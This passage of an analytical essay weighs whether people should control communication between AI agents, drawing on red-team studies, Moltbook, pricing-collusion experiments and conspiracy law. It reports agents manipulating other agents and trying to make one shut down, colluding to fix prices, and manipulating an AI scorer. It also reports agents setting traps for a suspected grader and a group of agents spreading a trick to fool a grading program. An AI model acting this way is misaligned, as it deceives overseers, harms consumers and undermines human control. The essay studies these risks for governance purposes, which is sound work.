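Other failures did need a second agent. One researcher talked Ash into writing a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and saving a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also passed the link to a third agent, Jarvis, though neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. Shapira and colleagues trace such failures to the fact that language models receive instructions and information in the same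 form, so they can't reliably tell the two apart.

In another test, a researcher wrote to the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but for a bad reason. They checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story were true. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, so they became more confident without any new evidence, because both had made the same mistake.

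#### The nine-day exchange

A false alarm led to the longest exchange in the study. Ash and Flux kept replying to each other until Flux's owner panicked and took it down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce an endless exchange on purpose.

In one attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and posted its source code to compare the two. Ash recognized the mistake but did not step in, and the exchange ended after about six minutes. In the next attempt, a researcher who was not the owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, starting with a question about how agents coordinate. They continued for at least nine days. During that time they designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

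The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, and OpenAI's mathematics agents used nearly that many per message. It is more worrying that a stranger could start the exchange at the owner's expense with one instruction, and that neither the instruction nor the agents had a stopping condition.

#### Warnings, true and false

The same study has good examples of agents correcting each other. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the researcher's pattern of requests and warned Mira, which replied that it would stop complying. Another agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden instructions to other agents.

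But agents can spread false warnings through the same channel as true ones. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported that a man with an invented name was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list within minutes. It also tried to post it on a public network for agents, and failed only because the network had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Corrections do spread too, as the objection says, but whether they prevail depends on how well agents can tell whom to believe, and these agents often could not.

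Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and one case is enough for that. Their study does not show how often the failures happen, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble and did not record every failed attempt. They also had no comparison group of agents that could not communicate. The software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. People initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely acted on their own even when told to, so the study is weak evidence about agents that act on their own.

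### Who answers for it, and who is watching?

When one agent's message leads another agent to do harm, either agent's owner could be to blame, as could whoever prompted the first agent, or the developers. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the user nor the developer should have expected the harm, perhaps nobody is liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people should expect of AI agents.

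A defender of free communication can answer that the law has long dealt with harms with several causes. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can claim the full damages from any one of those responsible. Hammond and colleagues agree that this could help divide responsibility for a group of agents, but only after someone has settled who is responsible for each agent.

Requiring a person to start each exchange would at least identify someone to hold responsible, though it might be the wrong person. If someone had approved Ash's message to Jarvis after reading the constitution, the researcher could still have added a harmful "holiday" the next day, and the approver would be answerable for something they could neither see nor prevent. A record of who changed the constitution would be more useful for assigning blame.

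Another worry is that agents could become too numerous for people to supervise, since an operator can copy one in seconds. Supervision would be easier if agents asked for help when they needed it. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents took actions suited to level 4 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had only a level 2 understanding. An agent at level 2 can't yet recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, so its supervisors have to notice problems themselves.

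AI monitors are the natural answer, since an operator can copy them too, but they have their own weaknesses. In another of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, a small language model wrote film reviews and tried to get the highest possible score for them. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told that it was a human. The researchers had first trained the model on 120 made-up documents that mentioned such manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would think of it unaided.

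Monitors might also collude with the agents they watch. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that developers can prevent this fairly easily, for instance by restricting the systems' communication channels and giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few people have tested this. Even if Drexler is right, his solution requires people to control which systems can communicate with the monitor. AI monitoring may therefore replace much human reading, but it doesn't remove the need for human control over channels.

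### Moltbook

Moltbook, the public network on which Ash had an account, connected agents belonging to very many different owners. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, and it opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only, under the slogan "Humans welcome to observe". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage on which Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Those figures imply that more than a million accounts had never written a post.

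In a March 2026 Guardian column, reposted by QOSHE as *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, AI researcher David Krueger listed some of the strange posts that had attracted attention, drawing on BBC reporting. Agents had founded a religion called "crustifarianism", wondered whether they were conscious and announced that AI should be served rather than serve. One front-page post proposed a "total purge" of humanity.

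Much of the activity had more familiar purposes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often they fall on the shortest path between two others in the network. The top account belonged to a magazine about fashion, music and technology, and several others in the ranking promoted cryptocurrency or helped agents issue it. The second-ranked account offered to connect agents "securely with each other" through a separate service. If that service worked as described, agents could have moved their conversations out of public view.

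#### How much of it was human?

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook was a society of agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part. Krueger's column concedes that people give the agents instructions and that the site has caught people impersonating AIs for promotion. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site limits direct human participation only in its interface. Agents post through a connection meant for programs, and a person can write a program that posts whatever they like.

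Impersonation may have been even easier. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database with millions of API keys, the codes programs use to identify themselves to a service. Wiz called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control". Someone with an agent's key could presumably post as that agent. All this makes it very hard to tell from the posts alone how many were dictated or faked by people.

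Ash's account shows that a person and an agent could both shape a post. Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash, in its own words, described the destruction of its email set-up as a success. A stranger's agent wrongly concluded from the post that Ash had deleted a password without authorisation, and put Ash on a list of "arrests". The person whose password it was had asked for the deletion and confirmed it twice.

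Moltbook did not stay independent for long. *Form Without Function* also cites a Reuters report of 10 March 2026 that Meta had acquired it.

#### Krueger's argument and the sceptics' reply

Krueger is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He sees Moltbook as a sign that artificial intelligence is on its way to becoming artificial life. In *AI agents pose untold risk to humanity*, he argues that an agent looks like a simple way to save time on small tasks, but that people will end up with less control as they hand more of it over. Consumers who don't trust AI still end up using it, so their distrust does not protect them.

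His conclusion goes far beyond communication. In a commentary for Fortune (2026) later that month, he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments would enforce by controlling or eliminating the computer chips it depends on. He held such views before Moltbook became prominent. In January, in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) had put the danger of extinction above all other questions of resilience. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports that Krueger thinks human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Moltbook illustrates his case, but he bases it mainly on what he expects from more capable systems.

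Sceptics reply that the activity on Moltbook was less significant than it looked. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that the network has some large-scale features of human social networks, such as short paths between members. It suggests that Moltbook may be largely "a thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour, with the structure of social media but no sustained exchange, or that agents may have a social life very different from the human kind. On the first interpretation, an agent's call for a purge of humanity is a language model's imitation of what people write on such sites, and is little evidence of what the agent would do.

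That is a good reply to the claim that Moltbook's agents were forming plans of their own, but a weaker one to the worry about how messages affect the agents that read them. An agent with access to email and files might follow an instruction it found on Moltbook whether the author was a machine with a plan, a machine imitating a forum or a person with a stolen key, so faked posts are also a danger. However, Krueger's column does not show that agents acted on the purge post, and one of Shapira and colleagues' agents refused to post a fraudulent message designed to spread across the site.

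People can share Krueger's worry about interacting agents without wanting to halt AI development. An essay published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns of the same risks and proposes international governance while there is still time to make sure companies deploy agents responsibly.

### To start, to stop or to watch

A rule that a person must start every exchange would have prevented little of the trouble. A person started the nine-day exchange. In Jones and co-workers' experiment, someone could have relayed every message between the two models by hand. The rule would have kept Ash from sending the constitution to Jarvis, but it would also have kept Doug from warning Mira, because their owner had only reminded them to check their email.

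The argument for control begins with the claim that nobody can predict a group's behaviour from its members. If that is true, the person who approves an exchange can't predict how the group will behave either. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason for humans to control an exchange once it is under way and they can observe it than for requiring them to start it.

A better, narrower version of the rule would let an agent's principal decide which other agents it may contact, and on whose instructions, without approving each message. This would have stopped the stranger who got Ash and Flux talking, but only if the agents could recognise their principal. Ash once mistook a researcher for its owner, and deleted its own memory files at his request, after he changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel.

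The argument more directly supports the power to stop an exchange, because stopping is useful against errors that nobody foresaw. Stopping one by mistake often does little harm. Flux's owner was wrong to panic but lost little by it. But a stop button has to halt everything the agents have started, including the job that Flux had scheduled to check for messages. Someone must also have the authority to use it. On Moltbook, each owner could withdraw only their own agent, and closing the whole site was up to whoever ran it.

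People must also be willing to use the power in time. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it. To get around slow human reactions, Hammond and colleagues point to the automatic circuit breakers in financial markets, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. People set the limit in advance, and the pause gives them time to think.

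Monitoring alone is the weakest of the three conclusions because it doesn't let humans intervene. Anyone could read on Moltbook that an agent had proposed to purge humanity, but readers could do nothing about it. Monitoring may be enough where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as when Doug taught Mira to download research papers. It also meets most of the requirements of the argument about responsibility, since it leaves a record of who sent what. Without monitoring, the power to stop an exchange is of little use, because people have to notice the exchange first.

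Humans should still have to start any exchange between AI systems that could do serious harm before anyone can interrupt it. Hammond and colleagues mention efforts to keep AI systems out of the nuclear chain of command. If a message between two systems could lead to a launch, a person has to decide whether to allow it before it is sent, because there may be no time to intervene afterwards.

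## The comparison with human cooperation, including cooperation in crime

Both sides compare groups of AI agents with groups of people. Supporters of free communication point out that people owe their achievements more to cooperation than to individual intelligence. They can add that although some people use conversation to plan crimes, societies punish the crimes and do not ban conversation. Supporters of human control answer that cooperation also makes gangs, cartels and conspiracies more dangerous than lone offenders, and that AI systems could cooperate against people.

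### The same premise on both sides

When Moltbook opened, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that human intelligence had exploded in recent centuries because people "got smarter as a network", and that machines were now doing the same much faster. Ramos quotes him in *Emergent Behavior* alongside more sceptical observers. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that the AIs of the time were "kind of like the cavemen of AI". *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, from Understanding AI, explains that he meant they were isolated and lacked cooperation and civilisation. Neither man was proposing a rule, but people who want to let agents talk can use the comparison to argue that isolation keeps agents primitive.

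Jack Skidmore draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise in a letter that the economist Tyler Cowen published as *Coordination and AI safety (from my email)*. He reasons that if people dominate the planet because they cooperate, the real danger is AI systems that coordinate without human oversight. He suggests building agents that interpret instructions from each other, but not from humans, slightly unpredictably, so that any complex plan would need a human go-between. Cowen replied that people might have to rely on some AI systems coordinating to put down others.

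Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, also attributes human dominance more to accumulated culture than to individual brains. He thinks the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a tribe. In his account, a tribe is more powerful than a swarm because it has shared norms, ideals and institutions, while the members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants do. Farrell and Shalizi would doubt that the agents formed a society. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, they describe AI as a vast store of human stories and practical knowledge that can act out what it narrates. On that view, agents that call themselves a collective may be acting out a familiar story.

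The danger is the same whoever is right about this. Baronchelli argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that the agents needed an objective, useful abilities, weak points to exploit and a way to pass on information, but no shared mind. Cooperation makes a group better at whatever it is doing. The calculation in which ten agents share every step they solve gives the same result if the three steps are those of a burglary.

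Comparisons with crime are common too. Twyman (2026), in *The Swarm of Autonomous AI Agents*, calls the agents' conduct a "criminal conspiracy", and the Sunday Times column *The AI Pandora's Box is open* (2026) likens them to the Crips and the Bloods, two American street gangs. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives a more careful account of how AI systems might cooperate against people. They could poll one another online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and use cyberattacks to punish members that stop cooperating. His argument depends on developers building future systems that have both roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

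None of these writers works out what the law on criminal groups would imply for AI agents, so the comparisons below with conspiracy law and prison letters are new analysis. Economists and competition lawyers have already drawn the comparison with cartels.

### How law treats cooperation for illegal ends

Under American federal law, people who agree to commit a crime can be guilty of conspiracy even if they never carry it out, though many conspiracy statutes also require one of them to take a step towards it. If they do carry it out, they are usually guilty of both offences. In *Callanan v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld separate sentences for extortion and for conspiracy to extort. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a group is more dangerous than a single offender because it is more likely to succeed, its members are less likely to back out, it can manage more complex crimes,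 and it may go on to commit crimes unrelated to its original purpose.

The behavior of AI agents gives some support to this reasoning. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together wrote insecure code that neither could reliably produce alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first used their message board to ask for help with a test. Some agents refused to join that attack, but *Flag Game* (2026) notes that the few agents that voiced ethical hesitation rarely changed what they did.

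Frankfurter's second reason is open to question, since a larger group also has more members who might lose their nerve or go to the police. Among AI agents, this check works only if some of them will report the others to a person.

Societies punish agreements to commit crimes as well as crimes themselves, sometimes before anyone has been harmed. They still allow people to discuss how a bank vault works, and a prosecutor who charges two people with conspiracy has to prove that they agreed to rob it. For AI agents, this would suggest rules about what they may agree to do, with monitoring to detect violations, more than rules about which agents may talk to each other.

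#### Adam Smith's register

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that when people of one trade meet, even for fun, the "conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public" or in some scheme to raise prices. Supporters of control could quote this, but Smith went on to say that no enforceable law "consistent with liberty and justice" could prevent such meetings, which helps their opponents. American cartel law fits his view, since the Sherman Act of 1890 lets competitors meet but makes it a crime for them to agree to fix prices, even if the agreement fails.

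Both of Smith's objections to a ban are weaker for AI agents, because a developer can cut its own agents off from one another and agents have no recognised liberty that a ban would restrict.

Smith also thought the law should not make such meetings easier. His example was a public register of everyone in a trade, which tells each member where to find the others. The cards that A2A agents publish similarly help agents find each other. A directory of pricing agents would worry him more than one of restaurant-booking agents, because the pricing agents' owners are rivals who could profit at their customers' expense.

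#### Letters between prisoners

The law allows prison officials to restrict communication itself, in advance. *Turner v. Safley* (1987) concerned a Missouri rule that let inmates write to close relatives in other prisons, and to other inmates about legal matters. Otherwise, inmates of different prisons could write to each other only if staff decided that the correspondence was in their best interests. Officials feared that inmates would plan escapes and assaults by post, and that gang members would stay in touch after the state had separated them.

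The Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, because it was reasonably related to the prison's legitimate interests. The majority rejected monitoring the mail as an alternative because staff could not read every letter and inmates could write in code. But the Court also struck down Missouri's near-total ban on inmates marrying, so custody does not justify every restriction.

Krueger has compared AI agents to prisoners, though without citing *Turner*. He told CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, that OpenAI had removed its systems' usual guardrails for a test. He likened this to taking handcuffs off a group of inmates, who could then cooperate and contact allies outside. *Turner* fits that situation fairly well because the developer had confined the agents on purpose, the danger came from coordination, and the agents could still have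 done their work under a rule against contact with one another.

The comparison with prisoners is much weaker for an agent that books flights, because nobody has had a good reason to confine that agent. Courts had convicted each of the Missouri inmates individually, while a developer isolates agents that have done nothing wrong yet. On the other hand, Missouri had to justify its rule because prisoners keep some constitutional rights, and a developer doesn't owe its agents a justification.

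### Sellers that never exchange a word

The comparison with cartels is the easiest to test. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms. In each round, both agents chose a price, then saw both prices and how much their own firm could sell. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit. Nobody told them to cooperate or punish price cuts, or that the rival was a machine, and they could communicate only through prices.

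The market came from earlier experiments by Calvano and co-workers. In its basic version, each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm does the best it can against the other's price in a single round, both charge about 1.47. An owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Calvano's demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
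| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The first cuts to 1.66, the second stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A firm that cuts its price gains 0.07 in that round. If its rival retaliates and both firms charge 1.47, the firm loses 0.12 in each round that this lasts. A single round of retaliation therefore makes the cut a mistake, at least for a firm that cares about future profits.

Fish and colleagues' agents quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level, but how far above depended on small differences in their instructions. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents told that a lower price could sell more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

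To find out why, the researchers restarted the experiment from an earlier round and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about undercutting lowered prices, an effect that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also stresses. The agents' behaviour fitted a pattern of reward and punishment as well. When a rival set a low price, they responded with low prices for several rounds, though the response weakened over time.

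Calvano's agents had already done something similar, but they used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs long and costly training, whereas a shop can start using a language model today. Fish and colleagues got similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and in auctions. Veras Neves and Bussmann also found prices above the competitive level in simulated markets with two sellers, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*. These are simple artificial markets, but the higher margins at German petrol stations suggest that the problem also occurs in real ones.

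Agents can also divide a market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which two firms run by GPT models could each make two products. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) has since used that market as the starting point for work on governing such agents.

Collusion of this kind may be easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), some differences between the agents weakened it. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen it, because the small one followed the large one's price, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* likewise finds that mixing agents does not reliably stop collusion. A plain instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, was much more effective. Prices fell to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the cost of production and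 below the normal competitive level. This helps if shop owners want to obey the law, but an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to add the instruction.

#### Sellers with a chat channel

*emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which three buyer agents and three seller agents traded for eight rounds and could message each other. The instructions explained how to send messages but not what to use them for, and allowed agents to stay silent. The sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning.

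An AI judge scored each game out of ten for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36% and OpenAI's o3 at 51%. The judge was also o3, so it scored its own games. The instructions told agents that another system handled risk checks, so they may have assumed that they weren't responsible for legal compliance. When the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging one another, some coordinated prices with buyers instead.

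### Would a court call it an agreement?

Fisher (2025) explains that "algorithmic collusion" covers several overlapping practices, though some people use the term only for algorithms that learn, without instructions, to avoid competition. American courts would probably not find an agreement in Fish and colleagues' experiment. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit price coordination as "not in itself unlawful", so a prosecutor needs evidence of more than parallel prices. European law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but it lets a firm adapt to what it sees competitors do.

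The auction sellers' messages, by contrast, would be excellent evidence of a cartel if people had sent them. One agent proposed a minimum price and asked the others, "Agree?" But a conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two legal persons. AI agents are not legal persons, and these agents' owners had never spoken to each other. Whether the owners are liable for such a deal depends on how the law treats their agents' acts.

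Ignorance of what their agents do may not protect firms. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Tech Policy Press raises the possibility that regulators may want to inspect the instructions firms give their agents. Inspection would catch an explicit order to collude, but it would be much less useful against a harmless-looking sentence about long-term profit.

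Lawmakers could instead judge agents by their conduct. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) points out that legal systems have often moved from tests of intent to tests of how a reasonable person would have behaved, because conduct is easier to observe. Lawmakers could, for example, prohibit pricing agents from punishing a rival's price cuts. Such a rule would be hard to write, because matching a rival's lower price is also a normal part of competition.

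Competition law emphasizes communication partly because human rivals struggle to keep prices high without it. A ban on messages between AI agents would break up the auction cartel, but it wouldn't stop sellers that keep prices high without communicating. Pricing is therefore a better reason to monitor what agents do than to restrict their messages.

### Where agents differ from people

#### Identical copies

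Human conspirators have different interests, and investigators take advantage of this. The US Justice Department offers leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. Copies of one model that work for one company may not have different interests, and investigators may find none that will inform on the others. This is a reason for humans to control communication between them. Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, quotes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on agents in the Hugging Face case that formed teams with their "exact duplicates".

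Because the copies are identical, the developer also has powers that no police force has. It can test one copy a thousand times to learn how the others would behave, and it can change them all by retraining the model. A developer that uses these powers can safely permit more communication. It is also unclear whether copies are especially good at colluding. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds no sign that two copies of one model collude more strongly because they converge on each other's behaviour.

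A thousand copies of an AI system with one owner may not count as a group that can conspire. Since *Copperweld* (1984), American antitrust law has treated a company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single enterprise, which cannot conspire with itself. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interview in *Q&A*, helped develop the idea that firms and states are agents with goals of their own. If the copies together form such an agent, messages between them resemble memos inside a firm. Firms are allowed to send internal memos, but they are responsible for what their departments do together.

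#### Speed

A manager who reviews prices once a week makes 52 decisions a year. An AI agent that resets them every minute makes 1,440 a day, as many as the manager makes in almost 28 years. Speed also makes collusion more stable, because a shop that cuts its price attracts extra customers for only a minute before its rival responds. This difference in speed mostly supports human control of communication between AI systems, since punishment after the fact works best when harm is slow, and here customers have already paid the higher prices by the time an investigator notices.

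*Cooperation*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, warns that agents may come to prefer other agents as partners because humans take much longer to return a favour. But slowing all communication between AI systems would also slow the ones that defend people. If Cowen is right that people will need some AI systems to stop others, those systems can't wait for a person to approve each warning.

#### Punishment and reputation

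In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) compares swarms of agents to crowds of teenagers who use their phones to gather at shopping centres. Police often turn up, he writes, but "there are no police for AI flash mobs". He would outlaw large swarms. His comparison doesn't quite support that, because towns send police to such crowds but don't forbid teenagers to text each other. It does show that agents lack a police force, and unlike agents, teenagers also have names, parents and a future to protect.

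Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in Noema magazine, build a broader argument on the same gap. They imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety captains turn back, some out of pity for the animals and some for fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will soon face this choice with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them. They say training each model to behave well is necessary but not enough, because well-behaved agents can lose out to agents with different values or none. They call the result a "digital state of nature", after Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people live in constant strife unless they have "a common power to keep them all in awe". His remedy was to have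 people give up some freedom to a sovereign, rather than to improve each person. Bariach and Law want as much effort to go into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves.

Their story is a better argument for institutions than for banning communication. Without the radio warning, all hundred boats might have fished among the whales, but nobody penalised the ten that did. The essay still weakens the argument that societies punish crimes instead of banning conversation, because that policy needs someone to do the punishing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) goes further and does not count agents as a society if they merely meet on the open internet, with no shared rules and no way to settle disputes.

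Bariach and Law may overstate the anarchy. Agents have owners, who have money and reputations to lose and can be taken to court. Norms can also develop without a sovereign. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how agents that observe and imitate one another can settle on norms and enforce them informally, although these norms may become entrenched or exclude agents that don't conform.

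Reputation can support cooperation in a gang as well as in a market. Morris writes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face created identity badges when impostors began to send false messages among them.

Threats may also have little effect on an agent. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that some agents in that attack set traps to observe a suspected grader, although they understood that this could end their own run. One concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The article warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into such behaviour. Still, the threat of shutdown can't deter a system that will accept shutdown to help the others. Shutting it down would still stop it, but weaker deterrence makes prevention more important, which favours human control of communication between agents.

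*AgentCity* (2026) proposes to enforce agreements between AI agents without a single sovereign by using smart contracts, programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out their terms automatically. It calls this "the sword without the sovereign". A smart contract can confiscate an agent's deposit if a payment is late, but it would be much harder to write one that determines whether two agents' matching prices were a coincidence.

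Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide powers among several institutions, as markets do. He would judge the result by whether someone harmed by the joint behaviour of many agents can reach a person with the authority to put it right. If such institutions existed, the lack of punishment would no longer be a reason against letting agents communicate.

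#### Complete records

When people plan a crime in private, investigators have to reconstruct what they said from diaries and testimony. A state that recorded every conversation to avoid this problem would be intolerable. But a developer can record every message that AI systems send on the channels it provides, at little cost and without invading anyone's privacy unless the messages contain people's data. This is the strongest argument in the comparison for allowing AI systems to communicate, because it means people can allow the communication and still check it.

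One reason for the decision in *Turner* was that prison staff could not read every letter. That reason is weaker for AI systems, because AI monitors might read every message. The Court's worry about codes remains, however, and a log contains only what passes through the channel. In Fish and colleagues' market, a log of messages would be empty, but investigators would have the agents' written reasoning, which human price-fixers don't usually leave behind. Replacing that reasoning changed the prices, so it at least partly caused what the agents did.

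#### Freedom of association

Free societies tolerate risky conversations partly because people have a right to them. Article 20 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects freedom of peaceful assembly and association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because exposure could deter people from joining. AI agents have no such right in current law, so isolating one does not wrong it as isolating a person would. This difference favours control more clearly than any other.

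Goldstein suggests that letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions could make war between them and humanity less likely, whatever their goals. This argument does not depend on AI systems having rights. But it supports including them in public institutions, which is compatible with restricting their private channels.

The people who use AI agents have rights. If two neighbours ask their agents to agree on a date for a street party, a law against that exchange restricts the neighbours, and the government would owe them a justification. It would also owe a company a justification for forbidding ten thousand of the company's agents to share ideas about a proof. But the company, unlike the neighbours, could not complain that the law had stopped it from talking to anyone else, because all the agents are its own.

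## Whether people can follow what AI systems say to each other

People can control an exchange between AI systems only if they can keep up with the messages and understand them. Keeping up quickly gets harder as a group grows, because n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,200 agents can form 719,400, almost 16,000 times as many.

Most pairs of AI systems never exchange anything, so the number of messages is a better guide to how much there is to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board behind the attack on Hugging Face. At 30 seconds each, enough time to read about 120 words, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to read them all.

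### Ways to read less

A supervisor doesn't have to read every message. The table below compares several ways to oversee those 1,200 agents, assuming that ten of the 70,000 messages belong to a harmful plan, every decision takes 30 seconds, and an AI monitor catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| What the person does | Time needed | Harmful messages the person sees |
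|---|---|---|
| Approves every message | 583 hours | All ten, before delivery |
| Approves each pair of agents once | 5,995 hours | None |
| Approves one shared channel once | One decision | None |
| Reads a random 1% of messages | About 6 hours | A 10% chance of seeing any |
| Reads what the monitor flags | About 6 hours | Nine on average, among 700 false alarms |

Approving every message is the only method here that lets a person stop a harmful message before it arrives. But the agents would spend most of their time waiting, and someone who has to approve 960 messages a day will probably stop reading them properly.

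Approving pairs of agents takes ten times as long as reading the messages, because there are ten times as many pairs as messages. It becomes practical if the agents may write only to an orchestrator, since 1,200 agents then have 1,199 links, which a person can approve in ten hours. Approving a whole channel takes even less time, but the person does so without learning what the agents will send.

Sampling messages is a good way to detect common misconduct but a poor way to detect a rare plan. If 1% of all messages were harmful, a sample of 700 would almost certainly include at least one. If only ten were harmful, a person would have to read a fifth of the traffic, which takes 120 hours, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them.

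People who read AI systems' messages carefully may still notice a problem too late. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics. After 57 minutes, when the group had correctly solved 37 of them, one agent discovered how to trick the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through a shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure. A person who spends 30 seconds on each message can read only 54 in 27 minutes, and someone who checked once an hour could have missed the whole episode.

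Larger groups of AI systems are harder for a person to follow. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem involved 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, and about 256 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. Shared files raise the same difficulty. According to Models Do Things' *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, the software company Cursor ran 2,000 agents for a week to build a web browser, and they saved 30,000 sets of changes to the code. Reading each set for thirty seconds would take one person 250 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

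### Fewer than ten agents

Davenport proposes outlawing large swarms because of these limits. He thinks a person can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents. He has expressed this worry before, in an article the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium lists as *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*.

His rule has the advantage of being simple. An inspector can count agents without understanding their messages, and nobody has to trust an AI monitor. The rule also applies before anything goes wrong.

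But the number of agents is a poor measure of how hard they are to follow. Fifty subagents that each send one short report to a lead agent produce 25 minutes of reading. Two agents that exchange one message per second produce 70,000 messages in less than 20 hours. If the rule exists because people can't keep up, a limit on messages per human reader would address that better.

A limit on the number of agents would also be easy to get around. A company could run a hundred groups of nine agents and let each group read what the others publish. Or it could write one program that works on fifty parts of a task at once and call it a single agent.

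A milder version would allow large groups but require one supervisor for every nine agents. OpenAI's group of 10,000 would then have needed more than 1,100 supervisors. The supervisors would also have had to talk to each other, because a plan that spans several groups looks harmless to someone who sees only one of them. There are more than 600,000 possible pairs among 1,100 supervisors, so even the milder rule would in effect ban groups of that size. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task, and for a mathematical proof it seems hard to justify.

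### Letting AI systems do the reading

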